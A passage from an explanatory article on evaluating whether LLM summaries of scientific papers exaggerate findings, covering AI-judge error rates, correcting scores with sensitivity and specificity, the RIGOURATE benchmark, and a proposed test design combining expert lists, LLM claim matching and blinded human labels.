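These figures are not better estimates of the real rates, because the test used an earlier version of the judge's instructions and contained no radiology. Deliberate edits are also probably easier to spot than accidental ones. Some of the 13 false alarms may have been real changes, since even the researchers often disagreed about which pairs were equally certain. Still, false alarms at this rate could not explain the highest rates, though they might explain the lowest.

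The direction of the judge's errors also matters, because the study's main finding is that increases in certainty outnumber decreases. Of the 13 false alarms, nine were increases and four were decreases. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that the judge is biased. A larger sample would give a better test.

### When the correction fails

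The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. For HallOumi, J is 0.67. If it were 0.1, any error in the numerator would become ten times as large.

Even if an AI judge finds no errors, the true error rate could still be high, and people need to check some of the same cases to put a limit on it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, makes this point.

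Comparisons between models are even less reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and use them to correct its scores for another model. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. On real exam questions, reusing the correction could lead researchers to conclude with high confidence that the worse model was better.

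The same thing could easily happen in a comparison of AI and human summaries. Suppose 30% of AI summaries and 40% of press officers' summaries overstate the findings. The grader falsely flags 10% of accurate summaries in both groups. It catches 90% of the AI exaggerations but only 60% of the human ones, perhaps because press officers exaggerate in less familiar ways. It would flag 34% of the AI summaries and 30% of the press officers'. If the researchers corrected both figures with the error rates from the AI summaries, they would get 30% and 25%. The AI would still look worse, by a slightly larger margin. People would have to label samples from both groups to find the mistake.

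### Exaggeration or fair inference?

All these tests compare a summary with a text, so they can't settle Grawitch's objection that a broader claim may be a fair inference from the results. *RIGOURATE*, a benchmark from January 2026, comes closer to settling it. James, Xiao and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and measured how far each claim went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper.

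Eight LLMs picked out the relevant passages, tables and figures, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments. The comments raised scores by only 0.028 on average. The researchers used the scores to train a model that rates new claims and explains its ratings.

This benchmark tests scientists' own exaggerations, but researchers could adapt it to AI summaries by scoring the abstract's conclusion and the summary's version of it against the same evidence. If the abstract scored 0.3 and the summary 0.7, the AI would have added exaggeration. If both scored 0.1, the summary would be broader only in wording, which would support Grawitch's argument.

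The scores still need more human checking. Two evaluators rated only 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (an alpha of 0.62). The papers are also all about machine learning, and a model that can detect missing experiments in that field may not detect that a trial with 103 treated patients is too small to show that a drug is safe.

### A test for summaries of science

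A better test would combine these methods and use each only for what it does well. Before seeing any summaries, two people who know the field would read each paper and list the details a reader needs, including the main result, the limits on it and any important null results. Making the list first stops a fluent summary from influencing what they think is important.

An LLM would then match each claim in the summary to the closest claim in the paper. Claims without a match are additions, which people should check. The matching needs human checking too, since a wrong match makes every later comparison meaningless. For each matched pair, graders would answer five separate questions:

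| Comparison | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Are these the same people? | "Some teenagers" becomes "teenagers" |
| Quantity | Are the dose, duration and size of the effect the same? | "Over 26 weeks" disappears |
| Certainty | Does one version sound surer? | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" |
| Causal wording | Does one version claim a cause where the other doesn't? | "Was linked to" becomes "lowers" |
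| Source | Does the claim come from where the summary says it does? | A regulator's view appears as a trial result |

Keeping the answers separate avoids the problem with Peters and Chin-Yee's coding scheme, in which a change of tense can count as much as a new recommendation. It also lets researchers use the paired judge for certainty only. An AI grader needs particular care when it assesses population. Peters and colleagues suggest that LLMs may write overly broad summaries because they interpret generics in the source more broadly than the authors intended. A grader that interprets "teenagers" as "all teenagers" in both texts would detect no difference between them.

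Omissions need their own score, the share of the listed details that the summary keeps. LLaMA's sentence kept two of the seven details in the conclusion of the dulaglutide abstract, or 29%. A test like FActScore might split the same sentence into three facts and find two supported, for a score of 67%.

To study how copying changes a summary, researchers would run the same comparisons along a chain of rewrites. Each version should be compared with the original paper, not the previous version, because a sentence could move from "may" to "could well" to "probably" to "does" in steps so small that the judge calls each one a tie.

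The test also needs human summaries of the same papers. Lyu and Ke's collection has 35,626 abstracts with short summaries that researchers wrote as notes on the references in their own articles. These would make a good expert baseline, but they could not replace press releases or news stories. Length would need strict control, because longer summaries have more room for both caveats and mistakes. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words. Lyu and Ke gave the models the lengths of those summaries as a guide, yet four of the five models averaged between 43 and 153 words.

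Finally, people would label a random sample of the AI and human summaries without knowing who wrote them, so that researchers could correct each group's results separately. Collecting 400 labels per group for each of the five comparisons would take 4,000 judgements. Belem and colleagues collected 2,580 usable judgements for about $500, paying each participant $4. Any careful reader can judge certainty, but deciding whether a summary has changed the population or implied a cause often takes a specialist, who would cost much more.
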